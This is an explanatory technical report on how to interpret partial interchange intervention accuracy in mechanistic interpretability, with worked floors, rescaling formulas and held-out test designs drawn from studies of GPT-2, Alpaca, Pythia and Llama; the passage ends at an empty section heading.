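# How to interpret a partial interchange intervention score: baselines, controls and rival hypotheses

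## What the score measures and why a partial score is ambiguous

An interchange intervention tests a proposed account of the algorithm a trained neural network carries out. Recovering such algorithms is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. A researcher runs the network on one input, overwrites part of its internal state with the values that part takes on a different input, lets the computation finish and reads the output. If the proposed algorithm is right about what the overwritten part holds, the output should match the algorithm's prediction for that swap. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

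Researchers need such an experiment because correct answers show little about how a network reaches them. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model from OpenAI, on prompts of the form "X+Y+Z=", where X, Y and Z are whole numbers from 1 to 10. There are 1,000 such prompts, and the fine-tuned network solves the task perfectly. Its accuracy is equally consistent with adding X and Y first and then Z, adding Y and Z first and then X, or adding all three in a single step. It is also consistent with infinitely many other procedures, since a network could include any number of steps that don't affect the answer.

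A high-level model is one of these procedures written as a causal model: a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. The running hypothesis here has a single intermediate variable, P:

P = X + Y
O = P + Z

These two rules determine the answers to ordinary prompts. They also determine what the output O would be if P took another value while Z stayed the same, which an experiment can check. GPT-2 has no component labelled P, so the researcher also has to claim that a given part of the network's state (certain neurons, or certain directions in the output of layer 7) carries P. This second claim is called the alignment. Every swap tests the algorithm and the alignment together, so when one fails, the algorithm may be wrong or the researcher may have looked in the wrong place.

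### One swap by hand

In this example, the base (the input that the network processes) is (2, 3, 4), and the source (the input that supplies the internal value) is (5, 1, 7).

1. Run the high-level model on the source. P is 5 + 1 = 6.
2. Run the high-level model on the base, but hold P at 6 instead of 2 + 3 = 5. Z is still 4, so the predicted output is 5 + 1 + 4 = 10.
3. Run the network on the source and record the values in the part that carries P under the alignment.
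4. Run the network on the base, overwrite that part with the recorded values, leave everything else alone and let the later layers finish.
5. Compare the network's output with 10.

The base, the source and the predicted output of 10 make up one counterfactual pair. Without a swap, the base gives 9 and the source gives 13, so 10 is not the right answer to either prompt. An output of 9 would suggest that the swapped part makes no difference, while an output of 13 would suggest that it already carries the whole sum. If the part carried only X, the output would be 5 + 3 + 4 = 12.

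An output of 10 supports the hypothesis, but it also fits the hypothesis that the swapped part carries Y + Z. In that case the swap brings in 1 + 7 = 8, the base keeps its own X of 2, and the output is again 10. The two hypotheses agree whenever source minus base is the same for X and Z, and here it is 3 for both. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the three-number example with base (1, 2, 3), source (4, 5, 6) and a predicted output of 12. On that pair, X + Y, Y + Z and X + Z all lead to 12. The worked pair in the appendix by Pîslar and colleagues, base (4, 2, 8) and source (3, 9, 7), does not separate X + Y from Y + Z either. The appendix also miscalculates 3 + 9 as 11, so its stated prediction is 19 instead of 20. A single pair is therefore weak evidence for any particular algorithm, and researchers run a great many pairs.

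### From single swaps to a percentage

Write D for the set of counterfactual pairs, N(b, s) for the network's output on base b after a swap from source s, and H(b, s) for the output that the high-level model predicts. Then

IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[N(b, s) = H(b, s)]

where the sum runs over all pairs in D and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Nothing in the formula rewards a near miss. An 11 in place of the predicted 10 costs as much as a 30.

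The addition task has a million ordered pairs of inputs, and order matters because a swap from one input into another is a different experiment from the reverse. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) defined the score over all pairs of inputs and noted that in practice one often has to settle for a random sample. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general definition, in which IIA is an expected value under a probability distribution over interventions, so the score depends on which distribution the researcher chooses.

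The choice of base-source pairs can change the score a lot. If every base serves as its own source, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy, and the fine-tuned GPT-2 would score 100 percent however it computes its answers. Pairs in which base and source share only the same X + Y are nearly as easy, because the predicted output is the answer the network would have given without the swap. Geiger and colleagues (2021) excluded such pairs by computing success rates only from swaps that change the output label. Their percentages are therefore not comparable with an average over all pairs, even for the same network and alignment.

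The 2022 paper contains a network small enough to show what an average can hide. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and it should output true only when both are true. It computes

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and answers true when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1. On all four inputs it is correct. The proposed alignment is that h₁ carries the first input and h₂ the second. With sixteen ordered pairs for each of the two variables there are 32 swaps, of which 26 match, so Geiger and colleagues report an IIA of 81.25 percent.

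A score of 81.25 percent is consistent with two fair descriptions of the original network. It could be said to almost implement the algorithm, or to fail every swap between two different inputs that should have produced "true". The high-level model predicts "true" for only 8 of the 32 swaps, and the network outputs "true" on just 2 of those. In both, the input (true, true) is base and source at once, so the swap changes nothing. A rule that always answered "false" would score 75 percent. But the network misses by very little. When h₁ is copied from (true, false) into (true, true), the sum is 0.45 + 0.55, exactly 1, and it must exceed 1 for the network to output "true". A single training update, which shifted the two large weights and the threshold by about 0.05 each, raised the score to 100 percent.

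### How the search finds the part to swap

Early studies tested candidate locations one at a time, typically the whole vector that the network computes for one token at one layer. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaced this with distributed alignment search (DAS), because a network may not give each variable its own neurons. For example, the paper describes a small network whose two hidden neurons hold its two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Swapping a single neuron's value gives wrong outputs on some pairs. Undoing the rotation, swapping one coordinate and rotating back gives the predicted output for every pair.

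In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, and DAS learns it. For the addition task the state after a given layer is a vector h of 4,608 numbers, 768 for each of six tokens. DAS re-expresses h in new coordinates by means of an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the vector without stretching it, and then swaps k of the new coordinates. If R stands for the k rows of the matrix that belong to the swapped coordinates, the new state is

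h_new = h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base)

The bracketed term is the difference between source and base in those k coordinates, and Rᵀ maps that difference back to the original 4,608 dimensions. Everything outside the k dimensions keeps its base value. Pîslar and colleagues tried k = 64, 128 and 256 at each of the twelve layers and found stable results across the three sizes.

DAS learns R by gradient descent, keeping the network's own weights fixed. The loss is the cross-entropy between the network's output distribution after the swap and the output the high-level model predicts, summed over the training pairs. For the pair above, the loss falls as the network puts more probability on 10.

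The search is therefore trained on the same hypothesis it later scores. Its loss is a smooth version of one minus IIA. It looks for the directions that make the network behave, after a swap, most nearly as if it kept X + Y there, and it would optimise for Y + Z in the same way if that were the hypothesis. Picking out a 256-dimensional subspace of a state this size also means setting roughly a million numbers, while the training set in the addition study had 256,000 pairs. An IIA obtained through DAS is thus the best score an optimiser could reach for the hypothesis. The scores in the DAS paper's tables are more favourable still, because Geiger and colleagues report results on the training pairs, from the best of three runs.

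### From exact subsets to a graded score

The first studies did not report an average as their main result. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) examined the language model BERT after fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their sentence pairs differ in one word, as with "not holding plants" and "not holding flowers". The proposed algorithm finds the relation between the two words and reverses it if the sentence contains "not". Geiger et al. ran about 7 million swaps at one location, one for every pair of examples, and searched for sets of examples within which every swap came out as predicted. They found sets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 among the 2,678 examples. Luck does not explain even these small sets, because if swaps had random effects, the expected number of such sets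 with more than 20 members would be below 10⁻⁸.

A year later, Geiger and colleagues treated this as a graph problem. They sampled 1,000 examples from a harder inference task, joined two examples with an edge if the swaps between them succeeded in both directions, and looked for the largest group in which every example was joined to every other. For the best-supported hypothesis, the group had 383 examples in BERT and 7 in an LSTM, an older kind of network that had done poorly on the task. They also plotted success rates, but preferred group size because the algorithm describes the network without exception within the group, which a count of successful swaps doesn't guarantee.

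The guarantee makes the measure brittle, since one failed swap excludes an example from the group. In 2022, Geiger and colleagues introduced IIA, a graded score, "to quantify partial success". They held that the higher the score, the more justified one is in reasoning about the high-level model in place of the network. At 100 percent over all pairs, that claim is sound for the network's outputs, but below 100 percent it is much weaker than it looks, as their own two-input network shows.

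### What 70 percent could mean

Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an analysis is mostly successful if 70 percent of the swaps succeed, or whether the high-level model could still be "a completely misleading explanation" of the network. The question mattered for their own work because every nontrivial hypothesis scored below 100 percent in the middle layers of their addition network. Several different situations can produce a partial score.

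The network may have no mechanism of the proposed kind. Some predictions are correct even without one, as "false" was in 24 of the 32 swaps above. Such predictions can account for a large part of the 70 percent if the task has few possible answers or if the swap should change nothing for many of the pairs.

The score may also be an artefact of the search. With enough dimensions, DAS can find directions that push the output towards the prediction even though the network never uses them that way on ordinary inputs. Geiger and colleagues saw IIA rise on untrained networks once the hidden layer was very large.

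The score is also subject to noise, because it usually comes from a sample of pairs and the search can end in a different place when it starts from a different random seed. The gap between a hypothesis at 70 percent and a rival at 67 percent may be due to noise alone.

Or the network may add X and Y first for some inputs and compute the answer another way for the rest. The high-level model would then be exactly right about the first group and wrong about the second. Pîslar and colleagues interpret their middle layers this way, and they built a method on this interpretation that assigns different inputs to different algorithms. They say their layer-by-layer scores establish the interpretation, which seems too strong, because each of the other situations also produces intermediate scores.

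The remaining possibility is that the swapped part carries a different variable that is correlated with the proposed one, which can happen even when the score is 100 percent. In BERT, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that matched the word-relation variable on every swap they scored. They then trained a second rotation inside that subspace and could split it, at 97 to 98 percent IIA, into parts that encode the identities of the two words. The subspace therefore stored the two words, and later layers could work out the relation from them. The same could happen in the addition task. If the swapped part held X and Y separately, a swap would carry both across, and later layers would add them to the base's Z. The X + Y model would then predict every result correctly, even though the network had not yet added anything at that layer.

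## Calculating the score obtainable without the proposed mechanism

A network that never computes X + Y will still match some of the predictions, and a researcher can estimate how many before running it. For each counterfactual pair, the high-level model produces the answer to the base, the answer to the source and the predicted answer after the swap. Comparing these outputs across all pairs gives the floor, which is the highest IIA that a rule can reach on those pairs without using the proposed variable.

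Three simple rules need no mechanism:

- The swap changes nothing, and the network gives the base's answer. This rule scores the share of pairs whose predicted output equals the base's answer.
- The swap copies the source's whole answer. This rule scores the share of pairs whose predicted output equals the source's answer.
- The output is always the commonest label. This rule scores the frequency of the commonest predicted output.

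The floor is the highest score among the three rules. Geiger and colleagues scored a two-input network at 81.25 percent. The first two rules score 75 percent on that network, the same as always answering "false", so the network is only 6.25 points above the floor.

### Three worked cases

The percentages in these cases were calculated for this report, not taken from published results. The calculations assume that the base and source are drawn independently and that the network solves the task perfectly.

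The first two cases use hierarchical equality, a task on which Geiger and colleagues tested DAS. The input is four objects, and the answer is true if both pairs are equal or both are unequal:

L = (x₁ == x₂)
R = (x₃ == x₄)
O = (L == R)

The swap targets L, so the predicted output is true when the source's L equals the base's R.

(a) Suppose L and R are each true in half of the inputs. An inert swap is right whenever source and base have the same L, which happens half the time. Copying the source's answer is right whenever they have the same R, which also happens half the time. The predicted labels split evenly too, so the floor is 50 percent.

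(b) Suppose L is true in 80 percent of inputs and R stays balanced. L is true in both source and base with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and false in both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so an inert swap scores 68 percent. The other two rules still score 50 percent. Because R is balanced, the task's answers still split evenly between true and false, so a researcher could truthfully report balanced labels even though the floor is 68 percent. Careless sampling can raise the floor much higher. If the objects were drawn at random from a set of 20, L would be true in only 5 percent of inputs and an inert swap would score 90.5 percent.

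(c) In the three-number addition task, the swap targets X + Y. An inert swap gives the right answer when X + Y is the same in both prompts, which happens in 670 of 10,000 combinations, or 6.7 percent. Copying the source's answer is right when both prompts have the same Z, which happens 10 percent of the time. Always guessing 16, or always guessing 17, is right 7.5 percent of the time, since these are the most common totals. The floor is the highest of these rates, 10 percent.

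| | (a) Equality, balanced | (b) Equality, L true in 80% | (c) Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap changes nothing | 50% | 68% | 6.7% |
| Swap copies the source's answer | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Always the commonest label | 50% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Floor | 50% | 68% | 10% |
| Rescaled value of a 70% score | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.67 |

The three rules can understate the true floor. In case (b), suppose the swap makes later layers treat L as true regardless of the source. That is the right value for 80 percent of sources, so the score is 80 percent even though the swap transfers no information about the source's L. This fourth rule, which fixes the variable at its most common value, is worth checking whenever the variable has few values or a lopsided distribution. It scores 50 percent in case (a) and 10 percent in case (c), with X + Y fixed at 11, so neither floor changes.

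### Rescaling the score

The last row of the table comes from

rescaled score = (IIA − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the ceiling is the score one would expect if the hypothesis were right, here 100 percent. An IIA of 70 percent gives 20/50 = 0.40 in case (a), 2/32 = 0.06 in case (b) and 60/90 = 0.67 in case (c). With the fourth rule's floor of 80 percent, case (b) comes out negative. The same headline number thus ranges from fairly good evidence that the swapped part carries something like the proposed variable to none.

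*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) already uses this formula for ordinary accuracy. It reports (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is accuracy and b is the accuracy of the best constant answer, so a model that ignores its input scores at most 0. The baseline needs only the constant rule because a task without swaps has no base or source answer that another rule could return.

A rescaled score of 0.40 can arise when the network uses the mechanism on different shares of inputs. The mechanism could work perfectly on 40 percent of the pairs while the network guesses at the floor rate on the rest, or the network could follow the algorithm on 70 percent of the pairs and do something systematically different on the other 30 percent. The rescaled score also becomes more sensitive to IIA as the floor approaches the ceiling. One point of IIA changes it by about 0.03 in case (b) and by 0.01 in case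 (c).

The floor can differ between hypotheses about the same network. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model tuned to follow instructions. The prompt tells it to answer yes if an amount lies between two prices and no otherwise. They tested four algorithms the model might be using. "Left Boundary" checks whether the amount exceeds the lower price, and "Left and Right Boundary" stores both comparisons. "Mid-point Distance" finds the middle of the price range, and "Bracket Identity" passes the two prices on as a single variable. To measure the floor, they ran swaps along random directions instead of the learned ones. These swaps scored about 50 percent for the two boundary models and about 60 percent for the other two. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to how often a swap should flip the answer, which depends on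 the variable.

| Hypothesis | Best IIA | Random-direction floor | Rescaled, ceiling 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | 90% | 50% | 1.14 |
| Left and Right Boundary | 86% | 50% | 1.03 |
| Bracket Identity | 72% | 60% | 0.48 |
| Mid-point Distance | 70% | 60% | 0.40 |

The last column applies the formula to the published figures, with Alpaca's task accuracy of 85 percent as the ceiling. Rescaling widens the gap between the good hypotheses and the bad ones, but the bad ones still score above zero, and that remainder needs explaining. The colours of the paper's heatmaps are scaled in the same way. The caption of the main heatmap gives two lower bounds, a classifier that always predicts the most frequent label and the random directions. These can differ, so readers need to know which one a rescaled figure uses.

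### What to use as the ceiling

Wu and colleagues use task accuracy as the upper end of the scale because a network that gets 85 percent of ordinary inputs right is unlikely to match an idealised algorithm on every swap. This upper end is an estimate, not a strict limit. IIA occasionally exceeds it, as in the first two rows above, and they point out that IIA could reach 100 percent on an imperfect network if the high-level model also predicted the network's errors.

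*CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of methods for finding linguistic features inside language models, uses a different upper reference, the effect of replacing the whole activation with the source's. It reports this beside each method's result, along with the effect of a random feature. It measures effects with an odds ratio, which captures how far a swap shifts the model between two continuations. DAS beats full replacement on several tasks. On one subject-verb agreement task in the smallest model, DAS scores 3.47, full replacement 3.28 and a random feature 0.03. Copying the whole activation evidently brings in material that interferes, so this ceiling is approximate too.

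Often the ceiling is too high to account for a poor score. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) transferred the position of the chosen option between multiple-choice prompts. When the prompt receiving the swap used digits as option labels, the model followed the source on only 45 to 49 percent of pairs, although it answered 95 percent of such prompts correctly. Dividing the score by 0.95 barely changes it. When the source prompt used digits instead and the receiving prompt had the original labels, the model followed the source on 92 to 96 percent of pairs. The researchers conclude that the model doesn't rely on the swapped part alone to answer digit-labelled prompts.

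Researchers can also avoid the problem by testing only inputs that the network answers correctly, which raises the ceiling to 100 percent. For the Left and Right Boundary model, this increased Wu and colleagues' best IIA from 86 to 88 percent. But if the floor stays near 50 percent, the rescaled score falls from 1.03 to 0.76. The alignment that looked complete against a ceiling of 85 percent therefore has a gap that the network's own mistakes can't explain.

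If both base and source must be inputs that the network gets right, though, an accuracy of 85 percent leaves about 72 percent of random pairs, and the score describes only those. The network may use the proposed mechanism on inputs it gets right and something else on inputs it gets wrong. A correct answer on both inputs also doesn't guarantee that the network can handle the combination a swap creates. The accuracy figure here also comes from a favourable range of inputs, since Wu and colleagues kept the two prices between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars apart because Alpaca made errors outside those limits.

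Eligibility can also vary within a single study. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), which studies models that judge text and images together, limits each model's swaps to pairs on which that model correctly tells the safe condition from the unsafe one. Its analyses of what a linear classifier can read from the internal state use all 57 text pairs and 60 image pairs, including misclassified ones. A difference between two models' swap results could therefore come partly from their being tested on different pairs, and the swap and classifier results don't describe the same population.

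Wu and colleagues also tested 1,000 examples that Alpaca gets wrong. The best IIA was 71 percent, which they call far above task performance, since task performance on these examples is zero by design. The right baseline is instead the score of a swap that has no effect. With only two labels, Alpaca's wrong answer on the base input already matches the prediction whenever the swap should flip the correct answer. For this hypothesis that is probably around half the time, to judge by the random-direction score, so 71 percent is some 20 points above the baseline. Their better evidence that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these inputs is that the pattern of scores across layers and tokens correlates at 0.84 with the pattern from the main experiment.

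### Why the trivial model always scores well

One hypothesis about the addition network scored 100 percent at every layer. Its intermediate variable is the final answer:

P = X + Y + Z
O = P

The trivial model, as Pîslar and colleagues call it, predicts that a swap will make the network give the source's answer. Replacing the network's entire state after a layer guarantees that answer, because the remaining layers then do exactly what they did on the source. This is true whether the network has already added the three numbers by that layer or still represents them separately.

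DAS swaps only part of the state, so its success on the trivial model carries a little information. According to Pîslar and colleagues, it means that 256 dimensions are enough to transmit the inputs' effect on the output. It gives no evidence about intermediate steps. The floor calculation shows the problem, because the trivial model's hypothesis is the same as the rule "copy the source's answer". On a perfect network that rule scores 100 percent, so the floor equals the ceiling and the rescaled score is zero divided by zero. On a network with 85 percent accuracy, the trivial model would score about 85 percent for the same reason.

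### Choosing the pairs

A researcher can lower the floor by choosing pairs whose predicted output differs from both the base's answer and the source's. The researcher draws a base and a source, computes the three outputs with the high-level model, and discards the pair if the prediction equals either of the other two. In the addition task, the two prompts must therefore differ in both X + Y and Z. About 84 percent of random pairs qualify, including some that do not distinguish X + Y from Y + Z, such as base (2, 3, 4) with source (5, 1, 7). On the remaining pairs, the first two rules score zero, and always answering with the most common total scores 7.4 percent. Fixing X + Y at 11 still scores 9.6 percent.

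Other studies build such pairs directly. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) studies networks that read a sequence and reproduce it. The researchers start from a target, the sequence the network should produce after the swap, and select each position with probability one half. They make the base by replacing the selected tokens with random ones, and the source by replacing the others. Normally neither input contains the whole target, so the network has to combine them. But for a sequence of four tokens, one draw in sixteen selects no positions, which leaves the base equal to the target, and one in sixteen selects all four, which leaves the source equal to the target.

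*Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) requires only that the predicted output differ from the base's original output, which rules out the inert rule but not copying. It also plots how often the answer flips in a baseline where both prompts use the same labels. In their DAS experiments, Geiger and colleagues balanced the hierarchical equality data across the two labels. In the third layer, where the search found nothing, the scores were between 49 and 53 percent, close to a floor of 50 percent. Balanced labels alone don't guarantee that floor, as case (b) shows, so a paper should also state how often the prediction equals the base's answer and how often it equals the source's.

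Using only pairs where the swap should change the answer removes a test of whether the swap alters things it should leave alone. For example, base (2, 3, 4) and source (1, 4, 7) both have X + Y = 5, so the swap should leave the answer at 9. If the swapped part carried X alone, the answer would change to 8, but the filter discards this pair, so the score would not count that error.

Filtering is more of a problem when the task has only two labels. In case (a), the filter keeps only the quarter of pairs in which source and base differ on both L and R. Base and source have the same answer in these pairs, and the predicted answer is always the opposite one. A swap that merely disrupts the network and flips its answer every time would score 100 percent on these pairs, compared with 50 percent on the full set. For a two-label task, it is better to keep all the kinds of pair and report a separate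 score for each.

Tallying the outputs shows more directly which rule a network follows. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) does this for the task of naming the largest of several two-digit numbers. It sorts the answers on 400 held-out pairs into categories, including one for hybrids that take the first digit from one number and the last digit from another. It also gives the same tally for a run with no swap and a run with a full replacement at one layer. In one example, the original numbers are 99 and 61, the altered ones are 12 and 61, and the answer after the intervention is 12. An inert swap would have given 99 and a copied answer would have given 61, so neither explains the result.

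## Testing the alignment on held-out inputs and values

An alignment that DAS fits to its training pairs may not work on other data. Scoring it on data the search never used shows how well it generalises. The result depends on what the researcher holds out, because a held-out pair can differ from a training pair and still share nearly everything the search could have memorised.

### What to hold out

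If a researcher sets aside a random fifth of the addition task's million ordered pairs for testing, every test prompt also appears many times in the training set. Each of the 1,000 prompts occurs in 1,999 pairs, as base or source, and about 1,600 of those pairs stay in training. Sampling fewer pairs hardly helps. With 5,000 pairs, 4,000 of them for training, each prompt appears in training eight times on average, and only about one prompt in 3,000 doesn't appear there at all. The state after a swap depends only on the states of the two prompts, and the search has already fitted its directions to both.

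Splitting the prompts before forming pairs prevents this leak. If the researcher sets aside 200 of 1,000 prompts and trains on pairs drawn from the other 800, the unseen prompts form 40,000 ordered pairs among themselves. Another 320,000 pairs mix a seen prompt with an unseen one, and these should get two separate scores, depending on which prompt is unseen. Pairs with an unseen source and a seen base test whether the swapped part carries X + Y for new prompts. Pairs with a seen source and an unseen base test whether overwriting that part removes the old sum from new prompts.

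Held-out prompts can still share their values of X and Y with training prompts. Each combination of X and Y occurs in ten prompts, one for every Z, and a random choice of 200 prompts will almost never include all ten. Because GPT-2 reads from left to right, its states for the first four tokens of "X+Y+Z=" are identical in all ten. An alignment could therefore pass the test by fitting each of the hundred combinations separately. To prevent this, the researcher can withhold every prompt that contains any of 20 chosen combinations, which again gives 200 prompts and 40,000 pairs. In language tasks, the researcher can withhold names of people or cities in the same way.

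| Held out | Still shared with training | What a good score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Nearly every input | Memorised base-source combinations |
| Inputs | Names, templates and values | Dependence on particular complete prompts |
| Entities or names | Templates and values | A separate rule for each entity |
| Sentence templates | Usually entities and values | Dependence on wording or word order |
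| Values of the variable | Usually templates | A separate rule for each value |

The rows are ordered roughly from the weakest test to the strongest. However, new entities and new templates test different kinds of generalization, and an alignment can pass either test and fail the other. Withholding both at once is stricter than withholding either alone.

Withholding values from training is possible because DAS learns directions rather than separate parameters for each value. If the directions encode X + Y, a source input whose sum never occurred in training should work as well as any other. The test can't be run on a true-or-false variable, because withholding one value leaves only the other, and the search then has no contrast to learn from.

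Withholding values can also inflate the score of an inert swap. If the researcher withholds the 60 prompts in which X + Y is 7 and forms test pairs only from these, base and source always have the same sum, so an inert swap scores 100 percent. Withholding the sums 7 and 14 together still leaves an inert swap at about 50 percent, compared with 6.7 percent on the full set. A better test puts sources with a withheld sum into unseen bases whose sums did occur in training. The two sums then always differ, and an inert swap scores zero. Every kind of split changes the mix of pairs, so each needs its own floor, calculated as the score of an inert swap on that split.

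### When training and test names do not overlap

A prompt in the indirect-object task reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the correct next word is "Juana". In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested an algorithm with one intermediate variable, the order of the names. In the order ABBA, as here, the second person gives and the answer is the first name, while in the order ABAB the answer is the second name. If an intervention swaps in the other order, the network should answer with the other name in the base prompt.

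They looked for this variable at layer 12 of the language model Pythia-410m and trained each alignment map on a million swaps. One map was linear, as in ordinary DAS, and the other was a reversible neural network, which can bend the space of internal states as well as rotate it. In the main experiments, the training and test data shared names but no sentences, and the non-linear map scored 100 percent even on a network with random weights.

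In an appendix, Sutter and colleagues repeat the experiment with entirely different names for training and testing. On the random network, they could no longer find an alignment, even with the non-linear map. On the trained network, the non-linear map still aligned perfectly, and the linear map's alignment was "reasonably high". The paper's main text mentions only that the map fails to generalise and gets a low score, so someone who reads only the main text could wrongly conclude that non-linear maps never transfer to new names.

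The paper also reports that its maps generalise to unseen test data, but doesn't explain why. The two statements are compatible because the unseen data for this task were new sentences about familiar names. On the random network, the map had probably learned something specific to each name, and testing it on new sentences about the same names couldn't show this.

But shared names can't explain every case. In the hierarchical equality task, the objects are random vectors, so almost every test object is new, yet the most flexible maps still scored above 80 percent on untrained networks. These maps have presumably learned to do the comparison themselves. Held-out data can reveal that a map is a lookup table, but a map that computes the variable itself will also work on new inputs. The perfect score on the trained Pythia model with new names is therefore weak evidence by itself. The contrast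 with the random network is more informative, although it comes from one model at one layer.

Anyone repeating this test should report the training score next to the test score. A high training score with a low test score on new names indicates memorisation. If both scores are low, the search may only have stopped too early, since Sutter and colleagues saw maps stay at a low IIA for a long time and then jump to a high one.

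Restricting the search to linear maps makes memorisation harder, but a linear map can still produce an effect that generalises for the wrong reason. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with one added neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1). No later layer uses this neuron, so it doesn't affect the output. The swap, however, acts along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Under the DAS formula, a difference of 2 in the neuron's value between source and base adds 1 to the verb-number coordinate. Gender then appears to control the verb, although the model never uses it that way.

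This alignment would pass a test on new nouns and sentences, because the neuron also encodes gender in those inputs and the verb direction still works. The paper reports such features in real models, on syntactic agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps that are slightly more flexible than rotations.

### New entities and new contexts in RAVEL

RAVEL, a benchmark from Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), has separate tests for unseen entities and unseen wording. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with 563 to 3,552 entities of each type and 50 to 150 prompt templates. The aim is to find a part of the network's state that carries one attribute of an entity, such as a city's continent, but not its other attributes.

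The Entity setting uses half of the entities for training, a quarter for development and a quarter for testing, with the same templates for all three groups. The Context setting splits each attribute's templates in the same proportions and uses the same entities throughout. A random quarter of the world's cities will mostly lie in countries and on continents that also occur in training, so the Entity setting tests new entities but doesn't hold out attribute values.

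Each alignment receives two scores:

- **Cause** is the share of swaps after which the target attribute takes the source's value. With Tokyo as the source, "Paris is in the continent of" should continue with "Asia".
- **Isolation** is the share of swaps after which another attribute keeps the base's value, averaged over the other attributes. After the same swap, "People in Paris speak" should still continue with "French".

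The overall score is the mean of the two scores. The isolation score measures whether the answer stays the same when it should, which a researcher can't check using only pairs on which the answer should change.

Huang and colleagues ran the benchmark on Llama2-7B and intervened at the last token of the entity's name. Ordinary DAS scored 56.5 percent on unseen entities and 57.3 percent on unseen contexts. Their variant, multi-task DAS, also penalises changes to the other attributes during training, and it scored 60.1 and 65.6 percent. Multi-task DAS improved on ordinary DAS by 8.3 points on unseen contexts but only 3.6 on unseen entities, which suggests that part of what it learned was specific to the training entities.

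RAVEL generally uses prompts that the model answers correctly, so a swap that had no effect would score about 100 percent on isolation and at least 0 on cause, or roughly 50 percent overall. Against that baseline, 60.1 percent is a modest result. Replacing the whole state scores 40.5 percent on unseen entities, which is lower than a swap with no effect, because it changes every attribute. All these figures are also slightly favourable, since Huang and colleagues tried each of the 32 layers and reported the highest score on the test split. They could have kept the test data untouched by choosing the layer on the development split.

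A split by entity can detect directions that work only on the training entities. The directions that multi-task DAS found for a city's country in early layers did not work on unseen cities, and the cause score was low. The cause score was fairly high from layer 8, and the isolation score then rose from 0.5 to 0.8 by layer 16. The early directions may have failed because early layers mainly represent which words the prompt contains, so a search there can fit the training cities one by one but finds no direction for "country" that other cities share.

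### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

A more demanding use of held-out data is to test whether the alignment predicts something other than the results of further swaps. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used alignments to predict whether a model would answer an unfamiliar prompt correctly. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, including the indirect-object task, the price-range task that Wu and colleagues had studied in Alpaca, and questions from RAVEL. For each task, they chose two changes that lowered the model's accuracy but left the problem intact, such as a new currency format or rephrased sentences.

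Their best method, counterfactual simulation, uses the unfamiliar prompt as the source and several prompts that the model answers correctly as bases. It copies the aligned part from the source into each base and measures how well the outputs agree with the high-level model's predictions. Those predictions use the value of the variable given by the model's own answer to the unfamiliar prompt. Good agreement suggests that the model has computed the variable in its usual way and is probably right. The method needs no examples of wrong answers.

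Huang and colleagues compared counterfactual simulation with the model's confidence and with probes, which are small classifiers trained to recognise correct answers from internal states. They scored each method by AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table compares results on familiar prompts with results after a change, for counterfactual simulation and for a probe on the prompt's last token.

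| Change | Model's accuracy | Last-token probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Indirect object, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| Multiple-choice exam, added distractor | 65% → 55% | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
| Instruction following, rephrased template | 97% → 92% | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

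The probe is better in three of the four rows on familiar prompts, but worse in all four after the change. Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions in eight of the ten changed settings, and Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 13.84 percent over earlier methods. In one of the exceptions, where the instruction-following prompts became longer, a confidence score reached 0.931 and counterfactual simulation reached 0.860.

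These results are good evidence that the aligned parts carry something the model still uses outside the training distribution. They are weaker evidence of which algorithm it uses, because Huang and colleagues took their high-level models from earlier work and did not test them against rivals. A rival whose variable also affects the answer might predict mistakes equally well.

Alignments with a higher IIA generally predicted better whether the model's answer was correct, but this relation disappeared as IIA approached 100 percent. Some early-layer alignments had a high IIA and predicted poorly, probably because the model computes the aligned variables whether or not its final answer is right. Huang and colleagues suggest that one might prefer the better predictor when two alignments have similar IIA.

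### Overfitted alignment or limited mechanism

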